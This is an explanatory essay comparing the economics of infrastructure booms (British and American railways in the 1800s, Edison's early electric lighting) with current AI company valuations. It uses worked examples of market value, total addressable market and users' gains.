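# Infrastructure booms from railways to AI: how market value has compared with the markets served

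## Market value, addressable market and what users gain

Since the 1830s investors have put very large sums into railways, then electric power, then telephone and fibre-optic networks, and now the chips, data centres and models of artificial intelligence. The earlier networks changed how people worked, travelled and lived, but their investors had mixed returns. Writers on AI now use that history to judge what AI companies could be worth.

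AI is most often compared to electricity. Electric utilities power almost everything in a modern economy, yet they are worth only a small fraction of it. The argument is that even if AI models come to do a large part of the world's paid work, the companies that own them will still be worth far less than the wages for that work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects his company to sell metered intelligence as "a utility like electricity or water". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) quotes this in his slides just before a chart of mobile networks' traffic and share prices. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans points out that electric utilities are low-margin, regulated sellers of a pure commodity. He thinks AI models are heading for something similar unless conditions change, though he also warns that analogies have no predictive value.

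In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur of Princeton looked at railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing, and concluded that "infrastructure providers rarely capture the value they create". They count cloud computing and chip manufacturing as partial exceptions. They report that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns of railway, electric and telecom companies, whereas they mainly blame the economics of selling a commodity. If Kshirsagar is right, AI providers may do better than those companies did, because nobody yet regulates the price of AI as states regulate the price of power.

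Utilities do make up a small share of the US stock market's value. In January 2026, the 46 listed American power companies and 14 general utilities had a combined market value of $1.42 trillion, or 2% of the $69.8 trillion for all listed American companies, according to NYU Stern's *Aggregate Values in US $ (millions) by Industry (US)* (2026). It is harder to say whether this supports the conclusion about AI, because the short version of the argument treats several different quantities as one.

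### The terms

A company's market value is what investors pay at a given moment for all its shares. It leaves out borrowed money, which utilities and railways have always relied on heavily to pay for turbines and track. Enterprise value is the market value of the shares plus debt and preferred stock (shares that pay a fixed dividend ahead of the ordinary ones), less the company's cash. For the sixty utilities it came to $2.48 trillion, 74% more than the value of their shares alone. For companies that make system and application software, the difference was under 4%. Comparing the two industries by their shares therefore makes utilities look smaller than they are. Utilities made up about 3.6% of the total enterprise value of American companies, excluding financial companies, which use borrowed money as a raw material.

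The total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every sale in the market as it defines that market. Sellers can define that market very generously. In 2019 Uber, the ride-hailing company, put its TAM at $6 trillion by valuing all the miles that people travel in private cars and on public transport worldwide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). An AI company can count the wage pool, meaning the yearly pay of the workers whose tasks its models might do. Narayanan and Kapur accept this for companies that sell "digital workers", whose market they take to be the economy's whole spending on labour. But the wage pool values the work at what people now charge for it, and a customer who switches to a machine will usually expect to pay less.

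The user gain is what a customer saves or gains beyond the price. Economists call it consumer surplus when the buyers are households. *AI will supercharge modelbusters*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), repeats an example from the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, that nobody asks a friend for ten cents to borrow a phone charger. The electricity costs a fraction of a cent, but a working phone can be worth a great deal to someone who is stranded. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that what users are willing to pay for AI is not the same as its price. Where several sellers offer much the same thing, they argue, competition leaves most of the new value with users.

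Profit also has two parts, normal and above-normal. Investors can put their money elsewhere, so they supply it only if they expect a certain return for the risk, called the normal return. Aswath Damodaran (2026), in *Data Update 5 for 2026*, calls it the "hurdle rate" because a business needs such a figure to decide whether to invest. Anything beyond it is above-normal profit. When that profit comes from innovation, it is called Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. NYU Stern measures the gap as the return on invested capital minus the cost of capital.

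The gap between what companies earn on their capital and what investors require varies widely by industry. American power companies earned 6.92% against a required 5.01%, according to NYU Stern's *Economic Value Added by Sector (US)* (2026), while system and application software companies earned 29.32% against a required 9.34%. The power companies therefore made about $20 billion a year of above-normal profit on $1.06 trillion of capital, and the software companies made $141 billion on $0.71 trillion.

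A company's value is the sum of its future profits, excluding any it must reinvest to grow, with each discounted to its worth today. Discounting is needed because a future dollar is worth less than a dollar in hand, which can earn a return in the meantime. At 10% a year, $100 due in one year is worth about $91 today, and $100 due in ten years about $39. A constant yearly profit that lasts forever is worth that profit divided by the discount rate, which comes to twenty years' profit at 5% and ten years' profit at 10%. Investors express a company's value as an earnings multiple, the number of years' profit they pay for it. They pay a higher multiple when they expect profit to grow and a lower one when they doubt it will last.

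### Why value divided by TAM is not a market share

Market value is a stock, measured at a moment, while total addressable market (TAM) is a flow, measured per year. Dividing market value by TAM therefore doesn't give a share of the market. A house worth $400,000 that lets for $20,000 a year is valued at 20 times its annual rent, but that 2,000% is not its share of the rental market.

Comparing an annual flow with a market value is a common mistake. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reportedly planned to show investors a TAM of more than $30 trillion a year, and Nolan's article puts this at roughly 40% of the value of the whole American stock market. The arithmetic is about right, since Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026) gives $78.7 trillion for the end of September. But stated monthly, the same TAM is $2.5 trillion and the ratio drops to 3%, although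 nothing about Anthropic or the stock market has changed. Nolan's other comparison, with a year of American GDP, avoids this mistake because both figures are annual flows.

The utility argument goes wrong in the same way when someone divides the utilities' market value of $1.42 trillion by a GDP of $32.5 trillion and concludes that they "capture" about 4% of the economy. By the same calculation, all listed American companies, worth $69.8 trillion on yearly sales of $22.7 trillion, capture 307% of their own sales. The ratio of market value to sales also varies widely between industries. In January 2026 investors valued software companies at eleven times their yearly revenue, power companies at 2.7 times and food wholesalers at 0.3 times. A company that made every sale in its market could therefore be worth a third of its TAM or many times its TAM, depending on its profit and how long investors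 expected that profit to last.

### From the cost of the work to the value of the company

A chain of six terms connects the two quantities properly:

Value = yearly cost of the work × share of tasks taken × price as a fraction of the old cost × company's market share × profit margin × earnings multiple

The first four terms give the company's yearly revenue. The margin turns revenue into profit, and the multiple turns that yearly profit into a value at one moment.

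Suppose some kind of work costs 1,000 a year, all of it wages. A machine takes over half the tasks, which used to cost 500. The only company offering the machine charges 20% of that, so its revenue is 100 a year. With a profit margin of 20% it earns 20, and at 15 times its profit the company is worth 300. Its customers now pay 100 instead of 500, so they save 400 a year.

The company's value is 30% of its TAM, but the owner gets 20 of the 420 a year that the machine yields to customers and owner together, which is under 5%. These figures are consistent because the first compares fifteen years' profit with one year's wages, while the second compares one year's profit with one year's total gain. At the same multiple of 15, the customers' savings are worth 6,000, compared with the company's 300.

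The terms of the chain also move together, which is easy to miss when someone multiplies out a row of guesses. Price is the clearest case. Suppose that the seller's costs stay at 80 a year and only the price changes:

| Price, as a share of the old cost | Revenue | Profit | Company value | Users' yearly saving | Value ÷ TAM | Owner's share of the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 85 | 5 | 75 | 415 | 0.075 | 1.2% |
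| 20% | 100 | 20 | 300 | 400 | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 60% | 300 | 220 | 3,300 | 200 | 3.3 | 52% |

The machine does the same work in every row, but the company's value changes with the price it can charge. If a rival forces the price down by 15%, from 100 to 85, the company loses three quarters of its value, though the cut makes little difference to customers. A seller with no foreseeable rival that can charge 60% of the old wage is worth more than three times its TAM.

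The example leaves out that people buy more when prices fall, which matters a great deal in practice. Narayanan and Kapur expect this with AI, and note that the extra demand could more than make up for falling prices. If customers order twice as much work at the 20% price, revenue doubles to 200. The users' gain also rises, but it doesn't double, because nobody wanted the extra work at the old price. If the value of the extra work is spread evenly between the old and new prices, that work is worth 300 to users and costs them 100, so their gain rises from 400 to 600.

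The last part of the chain is easy to check on real companies. The sixty utilities had revenue of $513 billion and a net profit of $67 billion, a margin of 13%, and investors paid about 21 times that profit. The software companies had revenue of $636 billion, only a quarter more, but their margin was about 25% and investors paid about 43 times their profit. With both figures roughly double those of the utilities, the software companies' shares were worth $7 trillion, nearly five times as much.

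Analysts can also work backwards from a market value to the revenue and profit that would justify it. This method, called reverse valuation, shows how much more revenue a company needs if its market takes longer to mature. In August 2026, when Anthropic's coming share sale was rumoured to value the company at $2 trillion, Damodaran did the calculation in a set of NYU Stern slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He assumed a generous after-tax margin of 30% and a cost of capital of 10%. Anthropic would then need nearly $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matured in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. To give investors their 10%, the $2 trillion value has to grow to about $5.2 trillion in ten years. Revenue of $1.2 trillion yields a profit of $360 billion, and $5.2 trillion is about 14 times that, a multiple close to the one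 in the invented case.

### Three measures

Arguments about infrastructure and AI slide between three different comparisons:

- **Value against TAM** is a company's or industry's value divided by a yearly market. It is best read as a length of time. In the invented case it is 0.3 years, so investors paid the equivalent of about three and a half months of the old wage bill.
- **Revenue against the activity served** is yearly sales divided by the yearly value of whatever the product supports. In the invented case it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
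- **Capture share** is the part of a technology's total gain that its owners keep, 4.8% in the invented case.

The market for American electricity is simple to measure. The four quarters of 2025 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 2211* (2026) add up to $639 billion for companies that generate, transmit and distribute power. That is about 2% of GDP, though nearly all the rest of the economy depends on electricity. (The series covers only businesses subject to federal income tax, so it excludes city-owned utilities and most cooperatives, which are not on the stock market either.) This revenue depends on the price of electricity and the amount people use, and it would be the same whether the utilities were very profitable or bankrupt. High revenue doesn't guarantee a rising market value. Evans puts mobile networks' worldwide revenue at a trillion dollars a year, but says their shares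 "have gone nowhere" in twenty years.

Testing the claim about AI requires capture share, which is the hardest measure to get because no payment records the user gain. That gain has to be estimated from what the work would have cost without the technology. Capture share also depends on whether the normal return counts as part of what owners keep. If the seller in the invented case has 150 of capital and its investors need 8% on it, then 12 of its 20 profit is the normal return and 8 is above-normal. Its capture share is 4.8% if the normal return counts and about 2% if it doesn't. The best-known estimate, the economist William Nordhaus's 2.2% for innovators in general, excludes the normal return.

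### Value that only reflects the cost of building

An infrastructure company's market value can also depend on what its plant cost to build rather than on what its customers gain, which weakens the inference from utilities to AI. If a power company has spent 1,000 on its plant and its investors need 5% a year, a regulator might set its prices so that it earns 50 a year. Discounted at 5%, those earnings make the company worth 1,000, exactly what the plant cost. It would be worth the same whether its customers valued electricity at twice the price or a hundred times the price. Competition can have the same effect without a regulator, because rivals keep building as long as they expect more than a normal return.

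In this simple case, where profits stay level forever, a company's value divided by its capital equals the return it earns divided by the return its investors need. For general utilities, that is 5.99% divided by 4.36%, or 1.37. NYU Stern's *Price and Value to Book Ratio by Sector (US)* (2026) gives their actual ratio of enterprise value to invested capital as 1.38. The formula is less accurate for power companies, predicting 1.38 against an actual 1.57. It fails for software, predicting 3.1 against an actual 7.85, because investors were paying for above-normal profits that they expected to grow. The actual ratio for railways was 2.90, between those of power companies and software. All these ratios are probably somewhat too high for old industries, because company accounts record capital at its original cost, which is low in today's money for track or turbines bought decades ago.

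Most of a utility's value is the money that investors put into it. If power stations cost twice as much to build and customers kept buying, a regulated utility would be worth about twice as much and its customers would be worse off. A utility's value is therefore a poor measure of how useful electricity is. It also doesn't limit how much other companies can be worth, unless they too end up earning little more than a normal return. Kshirsagar's explanation and Narayanan and Kapur's differ on whether that happens.

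Market value can also fall below the cost of building. The plant that cost 1,000 is worth 1,000 only while customers pay enough to yield the 50. Sellers of an identical product tend to undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of supplying one more unit. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, and Narayanan and Kapur expect to see it in AI models. Such a price can ruin a company whose main expense was construction. If two railways run side by side with only enough traffic for one, both may go on carrying passengers at low fares for years after their shareholders have lost everything.

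## Railways, 1830–1900: what investors earned and what users saved

Many investors in Britain's railways lost money on lines that passengers and shippers used for generations. The first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Two investment booms followed, a smaller one in the mid-1830s and the Railway Mania of the 1840s.

The first railway boom, in the 1830s, encouraged the second because it turned out well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the first boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. The lines cost 70–100% more than planned, yet by 1845 they earned about the revenue their promoters had forecast, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Dividends were then 5–6% of the money invested and rising, and a few lines paid 10%.

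Railway companies needed Parliament's approval for each line because they had to force landowners to sell. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national budget was about £50 million. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) cites an estimate that construction spending that year was 6.7% of GDP. By 1850 the industry's capital had reached £246 million, or roughly half a year's GDP.

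### Shares bought in instalments

Investors could commit to all this construction because they didn't have to pay for it at once. A subscriber to a new £100 share typically paid a £10 deposit and promised the other £90. The company "called" for the balance in instalments as it built the line.

These partly paid shares magnified gains and losses. If investors expected a £100 share to be worth £107 once fully paid, someone who had paid £10 and still owed £90 could sell for about £17, a gain of 70% on a 7% rise. Campbell found that in 1845 the average new railway share rose 107% above the deposit on its first day of trading. If subscribers had paid in full at the start, the rise would have been about 7%.

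Investors seem to have understood that buying partly paid shares meant owing the rest. Some of the Great Western Railway's £100 shares traded fully paid, and others traded with only £65 paid. When Campbell added the remaining £35 to the price of the partly paid shares, the two prices moved closely together.

At the end of 1845 the 186 new companies on the London market had shares with a face value of £158 million, but investors had paid in only £15.6 million, enough to build about 18 of the railways. Most of the calls for further instalments came between 1846 and 1848, during a financial crisis. Shareholders who lacked the cash sold either the shares on which payment was due or others they owned, and prices fell further. *The Economist* observed that shares in unfinished lines fell after each call by about as much as they should have risen. Some shareholders stopped paying, more often when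 the share was worth less than the next instalment. The company could then sue them or take the share back.

### What the promoters forecast

Promoters hired "traffic takers" to estimate a line's revenue. They counted the people and goods already moving by road and canal, then usually doubled the number of passengers to allow for the trips that a railway would encourage. Edward Watkin, a railway manager, later told shareholders about a traffic taker who had counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the result. The man concluded that the line would return 15% "by sheep alone" (Odlyzko 2008, *Technology manias*).

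Most forecasts were more sensible than this. For the lines that Parliament approved in 1845, the traffic takers expected a profit of about 7% on the cost of building. But Odlyzko argues that investors treated 7% as a safe minimum and hoped for 10%. They had heard for years that railway traffic always beat the forecasts. Passenger numbers often did, but revenue did not, because most passengers made short trips at low fares.

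The lines then fell short of even the cautious forecast. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. Together these errors turn a 7% return into one of about 2.5%:

| For every £100 of planned cost | Forecast | Result, with revenue 35% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | £100 | £150 |
| Yearly revenue | £11.40 | £7.40 |
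| Yearly running costs | £4.40 | £3.70 |
| Yearly profit | £7.00 | £3.70 |
| Return on the cost of building | 7% | 2.5% |

Campbell reports that 85 new railways promised an average dividend of 7.9% in their prospectuses. Those running by the end of 1850 paid an average of 1.9%.

Almost nobody added up the forecasts for the whole industry. Supporters of the boom talked of spending that would have brought total railway capital to about £400 million by 1850. A 10% return on that would have been £40 million a year, and the companies would have needed revenue of at least £60 million to earn it after running costs. Revenue of £60 million would have been more than 10% of GDP and as large as the country's entire tax burden. British railways took in £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852.

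The large market that railway shareholders expected in 1845 did develop, but fifty years later than they needed. By 1905 railway revenue in Britain and Ireland was £109 million, or 6% of GDP. The network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles, within the range that enthusiasts had imagined in 1845.

### Who lost, and how much

Railway share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849, according to the index Odlyzko uses. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had originally cost £50. They rose to £120 but had fallen to £20 when she wrote about them at the end of 1849.

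Investors who bought before the boom did less badly. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, followed the railways already operating in 1843. An investor who held them from January 1843 to the end of 1850 gained about 7% in total, including dividends, while other large companies returned 57%. The railways' dividends rose from 4.4% of paid-up capital to 7.3% in 1847, then fell to 2.9%.

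New branches did much of the damage, even to established companies. When shareholders of the York and North Midland investigated its accounts, they found that the lines approved before 1845 were earning over 7%. The lines approved in 1846 earned less than 0.1%. (For the 1845 lines, Odlyzko gives 4.15% and Campbell 0.6%, both from accounts of the same inquiry.)

Ordinary shareholders bore most of the loss. Railway companies had paid for expansion by borrowing at high rates and issuing preference shares, and the holders of those securities almost always did very well. So did the shareholders of lines that bigger companies bought or leased. Landowners also gained, because they sold land to the railways at good prices and their remaining land rose in value. Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of the £200 million they put into the mania.

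It is harder to say whether promoters gained or lost. A promoter who subscribed for shares and sold them on the first day could double the deposit, but many kept a stake in their own schemes. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) found that members of the committees that set up new railways provided 18.5% of the capital for the schemes they promoted. These members' investments did no better than other people's on the first day, and they tended to choose lines that did worse later.

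### How irrational were the investors?

Odlyzko calls the mania a "collective hallucination". He argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have worked out from published figures, with ordinary arithmetic, that the industry as a whole would disappoint. That October, the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey pointing to the problem, but investors kept paying for construction for years.

Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but rational. He compared railway share prices with those of other companies in each of 417 weeks, allowing for differences in risk and size. Railways looked too expensive in 80 of those weeks. The overpricing disappeared once he also allowed for how dividends actually changed over the next two years, but it reappeared in 41 weeks when he extended this to six years. Investors had therefore predicted dividends about right for the next two years, but not for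 the years after that. Campbell adds that they could hardly have foreseen the potato blight of 1845 or the financial crisis of 1847.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Campbell tests whether investors priced established railways consistently with other shares, while Odlyzko asks whether the whole industry could ever earn what investors expected. Odlyzko has the stronger case on whether the new lines could pay. Two years of foresight is not much for an asset that should last for decades. If a share pays a constant dividend forever and investors discount it at 5% a year, the first two years account for only about 9% of its value. Bad harvests also don't explain why the newest lines earned almost nothing while the older ones still made 7%.

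Most of the money came from people who knew business, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake either. Campbell and Turner examined the two lists of subscribers that Parliament printed and found that merchants supplied 31% of the capital and directors of existing railways 15%. Women and clergymen, often portrayed as naive investors, supplied 1.2%. One list left out anyone who had subscribed less than £2,000, so small investors were probably more numerous than these figures imply. Inexperienced investors did tend to pick worse railways, and in the Great Western they were more likely to buy late and lose money. But merchants and railway directors invested in the same overbuilt industry during the mania, as did Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill.

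### The American boom and the crash of 1873

American railways relied far more on bonds than British ones did. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) writes in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the American network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865, when the Civil War ended, and 1872. He puts spending at its peak in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. Bonds paid for more than three quarters of the construction. In Britain the proportions were roughly the reverse, with the lines under construction in late 1845 permitted to raise £51 million in shares and £16 million in loans.

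The mix of debt and equity determines who loses money when a line earns less than expected. Suppose a railway cost 100 to build and earns 4 a year, and lenders charge 6%. If it borrowed 25, it owes 1.5 a year in interest and has 2.5 left for its shareholders, a return of 3.3%. If the same railway borrowed 75, it owes 4.5, which is more than it earns, so its shareholders get nothing and its bondholders aren't paid in full.

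Many American lines were in this position before the crash. Companies had built duplicate routes, and much of the new track ran through thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends.

The largest project was the Northern Pacific, which was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. The banker Jay Cooke, who had sold the Union's bonds to the public during the Civil War, agreed to raise $100 million for it. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European markets where American railways usually sold their bonds, and by early 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railway his bank's deposits, although customers could withdraw them at any time and the railway would need years to repay the loans.

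On September 18, 1873, the big New York banks stopped lending to Cooke, the Northern Pacific's chief promoter, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Within two years, railways had stopped paying interest on a third of all American railway bonds, and construction of new lines had halted. Bondholders had first claim on the track and its earnings, so a missed payment did not mean a total loss. But lenders, who had done well out of the British mania, shared in the American losses, as did Cooke.

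Construction revived, and two more booms and busts followed before 1896. Over the 1870s and 1880s, Americans spent an average of about 2.5% of GDP a year on building railways.

### Measuring what users saved

The historians William Quinn and John Turner, and Odlyzko, gave the journalist Tim Harford a less positive view of the British mania than the common one, which is that the bubble turned out well because the country got its railways (Harford, 2025, *Are bubbles good, actually?*). Companies had built competing lines where one would have been enough. Campbell notes, however, that the new lines shortened journeys and so benefited the economy, though not their owners.

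Economic historians measure that benefit by the social saving, the extra cost an economy would have borne in a given year had it done the same work without railways. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a year and find out how much the railways carried, and how far.
2. Work out what it would have cost to move the same loads by the next best means, such as canal boats and wagons. Include the cost of delay, damage and the extra stock that merchants need when canals freeze.
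3. Subtract what customers actually paid the railways.
4. Divide the difference by national income.

Suppose a railway carries 1,000 tons of grain for $2 a ton, and moving it by wagon and boat would have cost $6 a ton. The social saving is $4,000. This probably overstates what users would lose without the railway, because farmers would send less grain at $6 a ton. If they sent only 600 tons, and demand fell evenly as the price rose, users would lose $3,200.

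Robert Fogel made the method famous in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He worked out how Americans could have moved their freight in 1890 without railways, using rivers and the canals and roads they had or could have built, and put the social saving at less than 5% of national product. His estimate challenged many historians' view that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Boats were often cheaper than trains per mile, so most of the saving came from avoiding the costs of slow water transport and of hauling goods by wagon to and from the water.

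British estimates are higher, partly because they include passengers. Gary Hawke, in *Railways and Economic Growth in England and Wales* (1970), estimated that railways saved about 6% to 11% of national income in 1865, depending on how much passengers valued comfort. Tim Leunig, in *Time is Money* (2006), added the value of the time passengers saved. Many third-class passengers would otherwise have walked, so a cheap train could save them most of a day. Leunig estimated that the saving to passengers had reached about 14% of national income by 1912.

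The economist Paul David raised a more basic objection to Fogel's work in 1969. He argued that cheap transport lowers the cost of existing shipments but also lets factories sell to bigger markets and produce on a larger scale, and that the social saving misses those gains.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried to capture some of them through the price of land. In a 2016 article, they calculated each American county's "market access", which is high when the county can reach many large markets cheaply. Farmland rose in value where railways improved that access. From this relationship they estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%. They used an interest rate to convert that loss into a yearly loss of income, which came to a little over 3% of national product. This estimate covers agriculture alone and is only moderately higher than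 Fogel's comparable figure.

Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg reached a far larger figure in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), a study of manufacturing. They estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railways.

Most of the gap comes from Fogel's assumption that another dollar of labour and materials adds just a dollar of output everywhere. If that holds, the whole gain from cheaper transport is the labour and materials it frees for other uses, which is what his method counts. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that in many counties another dollar of inputs added much more than a dollar of output, as can happen when factories have trouble borrowing or hold prices above their costs. When railways helped those factories expand, the economy gained more than the saving on freight. Their result therefore depends on how well they measured the difference between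 what extra inputs cost and what they added to output.

The choice greatly affects the owners' capture share. Suppose railway owners earn 3% of GDP, including their normal return. They keep 38% of the total gain if users gain another 5% of GDP, but 11% if users gain 25%.

### The Union Pacific

In an earlier book, *The Union Pacific Railroad* (1960), Fogel estimated both the private and the social return on the Union Pacific, the eastern part of the first transcontinental railway, which opened in 1869. He compared the line's yearly profit with what it had cost to build, and got an average private return of 11.6% for the 1870s. He then added the income that the railway had created for others, which he estimated from the rise in the value of land near the track, and got a social return of 29.9%.

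The Union Pacific received about 39% of the yearly gain, including the normal return on capital. If investors needed an 8% return to cover the risk, the railway earned 3.6 percentage points more than that, or about 12% of the gain. Both shares are well above the 2.2% that Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, though the railway had no transcontinental rival in that decade.

Not everyone who bought the railway's securities earned 11.6%. The line's promoters owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railway pay it far more than the work cost, so they made their profit while the track was being laid. This left the railway with more bonds and shares than its real cost justified, and later investors had to split its earnings across all of these securities.

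### When railways were most of the stock market

In 1900, railways made up 63% of the American stock market's value and almost half of the British market's, whereas utilities make up about 2% of the American market today. These figures come from the finance scholars Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, as cited in TEBI's *AI and stock returns*. An infrastructure industry can therefore dominate the stock market for decades, even when it raises much of its money through bonds.

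This is a problem for anyone who argues, by analogy with utilities, that AI companies must end up as a small part of the market. But it doesn't show that railways kept a large share of the value they created. They had absorbed enormous amounts of capital and, as with today's utilities, much of their market value may just have been the money investors had put in. Many other large businesses were still privately held, so 63% of the stock market was a much smaller share of the economy.

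By 2015 railways made up less than 1% of the American stock market, yet their shareholders had done well. A dollar invested in American railway shares at the start of 1900, with dividends reinvested, grew to $62,716 by the end of 2014, or about 10.1% a year. A dollar in the whole market grew to $39,134, or about 9.6% a year. An industry's weight in the market can fall sharply while its investors do well, because the industry pays out its profits as dividends and newer industries list their own shares.

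British investors fared worse. Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, in *How good was the profitability of British railways, 1870-1912?*, found that after the mid-1870s the big railway companies generally earned less on their capital than investors required. People who bought shares between 1870 and the late 1890s could still do quite well, because share prices were low compared with dividends. After 1897, shareholders made little or nothing in real terms.

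## Electric lighting companies, 1878–1907

Railway promoters had estimated their market by counting the traffic on roads and canals. The first investors in electric power could estimate theirs more easily, from what people already spent on gas lighting. Gas companies made gas from coal and piped it to homes, shops and street lamps. An electric company that won those customers would collect their yearly bills, so gas lighting became electricity's first total addressable market.

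Electric arc lamps already existed. In these, current jumps between two carbon rods and produces a glare that suits a street or a railway station but is far too bright for a room. Street lighting brought in less than a tenth of gas companies' revenue. Thomas Edison wanted the rest of that revenue, so he needed an incandescent lamp, in which current heats a thin filament inside a glass bulb. He wrote in a notebook that his aim was "exact imitation of all done by gas" (quoted in Martin, *Forty Years of Edison Service*, 1922).

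### Gas shares and Edison shares

In October 1878, *The Times* of London published Edison's claim that he could divide electric light into small lamps. He did not yet have a practical lamp, but many gas shares fell by 5–10% that week, according to *The Spectator*, a British weekly. Newspapers were reporting that the new light would cost a twentieth as much as gas. *The Spectator* reasoned that this would make the gas works nearly useless if true, and was surprised that the shares hadn't halved. But it doubted the cost estimate and thought the gas companies might end up selling electric light themselves.

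The scare also reached New York, where the New York Graphic's *The Gas Stock Scare* tried to calm shareholders in February 1879. At the end of that year *The Times* described working lamps at Edison's laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey, and put their cost at a fortieth of the price of gas. Gas shares again lost 5–10%. The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* called this panic milder than the first, because shareholders now preferred to see Edison's light before selling. They had good reason to wait, as Shiman's *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993) found that gas shares had soon recovered after the 1878 scare and that gas companies went on making high profits through the 1880s.

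Edison's backers, who included men from the telegraph company Western Union and the bank Drexel, Morgan, formed the Edison Electric Light Company in October 1878 to own his lighting patents. In *Letter from Francis Robbins Upton to Elijah Wood Upton, December 28th, 1879*, Francis Upton, who tested the lamps at Menlo Park, reported that a share with a face value of $100 had sold the day before for $3,500. He added that someone had just paid him $50 for the right to buy five of his shares at $5,000 each within a week. The buyer was betting $10 a share that the price would rise by more than another 43%.

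Comparing the value of Edison's company with the market it hoped to take requires the number of shares, which Upton didn't mention, and the gas industry's yearly revenue from lighting, which is also missing. Even with 10,000 shares at $3,500 each, the company would have been worth $35 million, about 2% of the $1.5 billion that Martin says had been invested in gas by 1879. The $3,500 price comes from a single sale, which is weak evidence of what all the shares would have fetched.

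In January 1882 the Edison Electric Light Co estimated the cost and revenue of a power station for a one-square-mile district that had 33,000 gas jets. The company assumed that the station would replace every jet and bring in $13.50 a year for each, or $445,500 in total. Running costs would be $97,300 a year, leaving $348,200, an 80% annual return on the $434,500 cost of building the plant.

### Pearl Street

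Edison's first permanent central station opened on Pearl Street in lower Manhattan on September 4, 1882. It served the financial district, and its customers included banks, newspapers and the offices of his investors. A separate local company, the Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York, built and owned the station and paid the parent company to use its patents.

On its first day in 1882, the Pearl Street station served about 85 customers with a total of 400 lamps, according to Sulzberger in *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*. A year later, 513 customers had about 10,000 lamps. The company charged nothing for current until early 1883. That November it billed customers $9,102, and the station began to make a profit in 1884, according to Power Magazine.

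The station's owners had expected to spend $250,000, but it cost more than twice that. The buildings, machinery and underground wiring came to about $300,000, and interest, administration and patent fees took the total above $500,000, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, a scholarly edition of Edison's records. In November 1882 the engineer Charles Clarke expected the final cost to be $557,000.

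| | Company's estimate for one square mile, January 1882 | Pearl Street |
|---|---|---|
| Gas jets in the district | 33,000 | about 18,000 |
| Electric lamps | 33,000 | about 10,000 after a year |
| Cost | $434,500 | $557,000 |
| Yearly revenue | $445,500 | about $109,000, at the rate of November 1883 |
| Yearly return | 80% | 4–5% in 1885 |

Revenue per lamp was about $11 a year, not far below the estimate of $13.50 (though $11 is probably too high, because November is a dark month). But the station had too few lamps for what it cost. The local company's contract also made it responsible for all costs above the original budget. A committee that reported in June 1885 to the Edison Electric Illuminating Co and its sister companies found that the overrun had almost ruined the local company, which couldn't afford a second station uptown. The committee thought these troubles had done more than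 anything else to delay Edison companies in Boston, Philadelphia and other cities.

Electric light was not cheaper than gas. New York gas cost $2.25 per thousand cubic feet in the early 1880s, and an ordinary burner used five cubic feet an hour, so gas light cost about 1.1 cents an hour. *Report from Charles Lorenzo Clarke, November 14th, 1882* put the cost of running an electric lamp at 1.3 cents an hour. According to an old biography of Edison, reprinted by Sciensity (2013), customers' electric bills "compared fairly with gas bills". Customers were paying for a better light, which did not flicker, smell or heat the room.

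In 1883, New York City's seven main gas companies could have cut their prices by almost half without losing money. They spent $1.18 to make gas that they sold for $2.17, according to a New York Senate inquiry cited by Shiman. They kept their prices up because electric stations were still too small to be worth a price war. The price of gas in New York did fall to $1.50 by 1885, but mainly because a new gas company entered the market and the state then passed a law lowering the price.

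Edison's investors were right about how much people spent on lighting, but they assumed too easily that a new technology would take that spending away from companies that had already built their plant and had a profit margin of 46%.

### The British boom of 1882

British investors put in far more money than American ones at this stage, mostly into arc lighting. The Anglo-American Brush company had bought the rights outside North America to the arc lamps of the American inventor Charles Brush. It sold regional rights to other new companies, which sold their own shares to the public. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) reports that 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in London in 1882, almost half of it by Anglo-American Brush and its regional companies. Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886.

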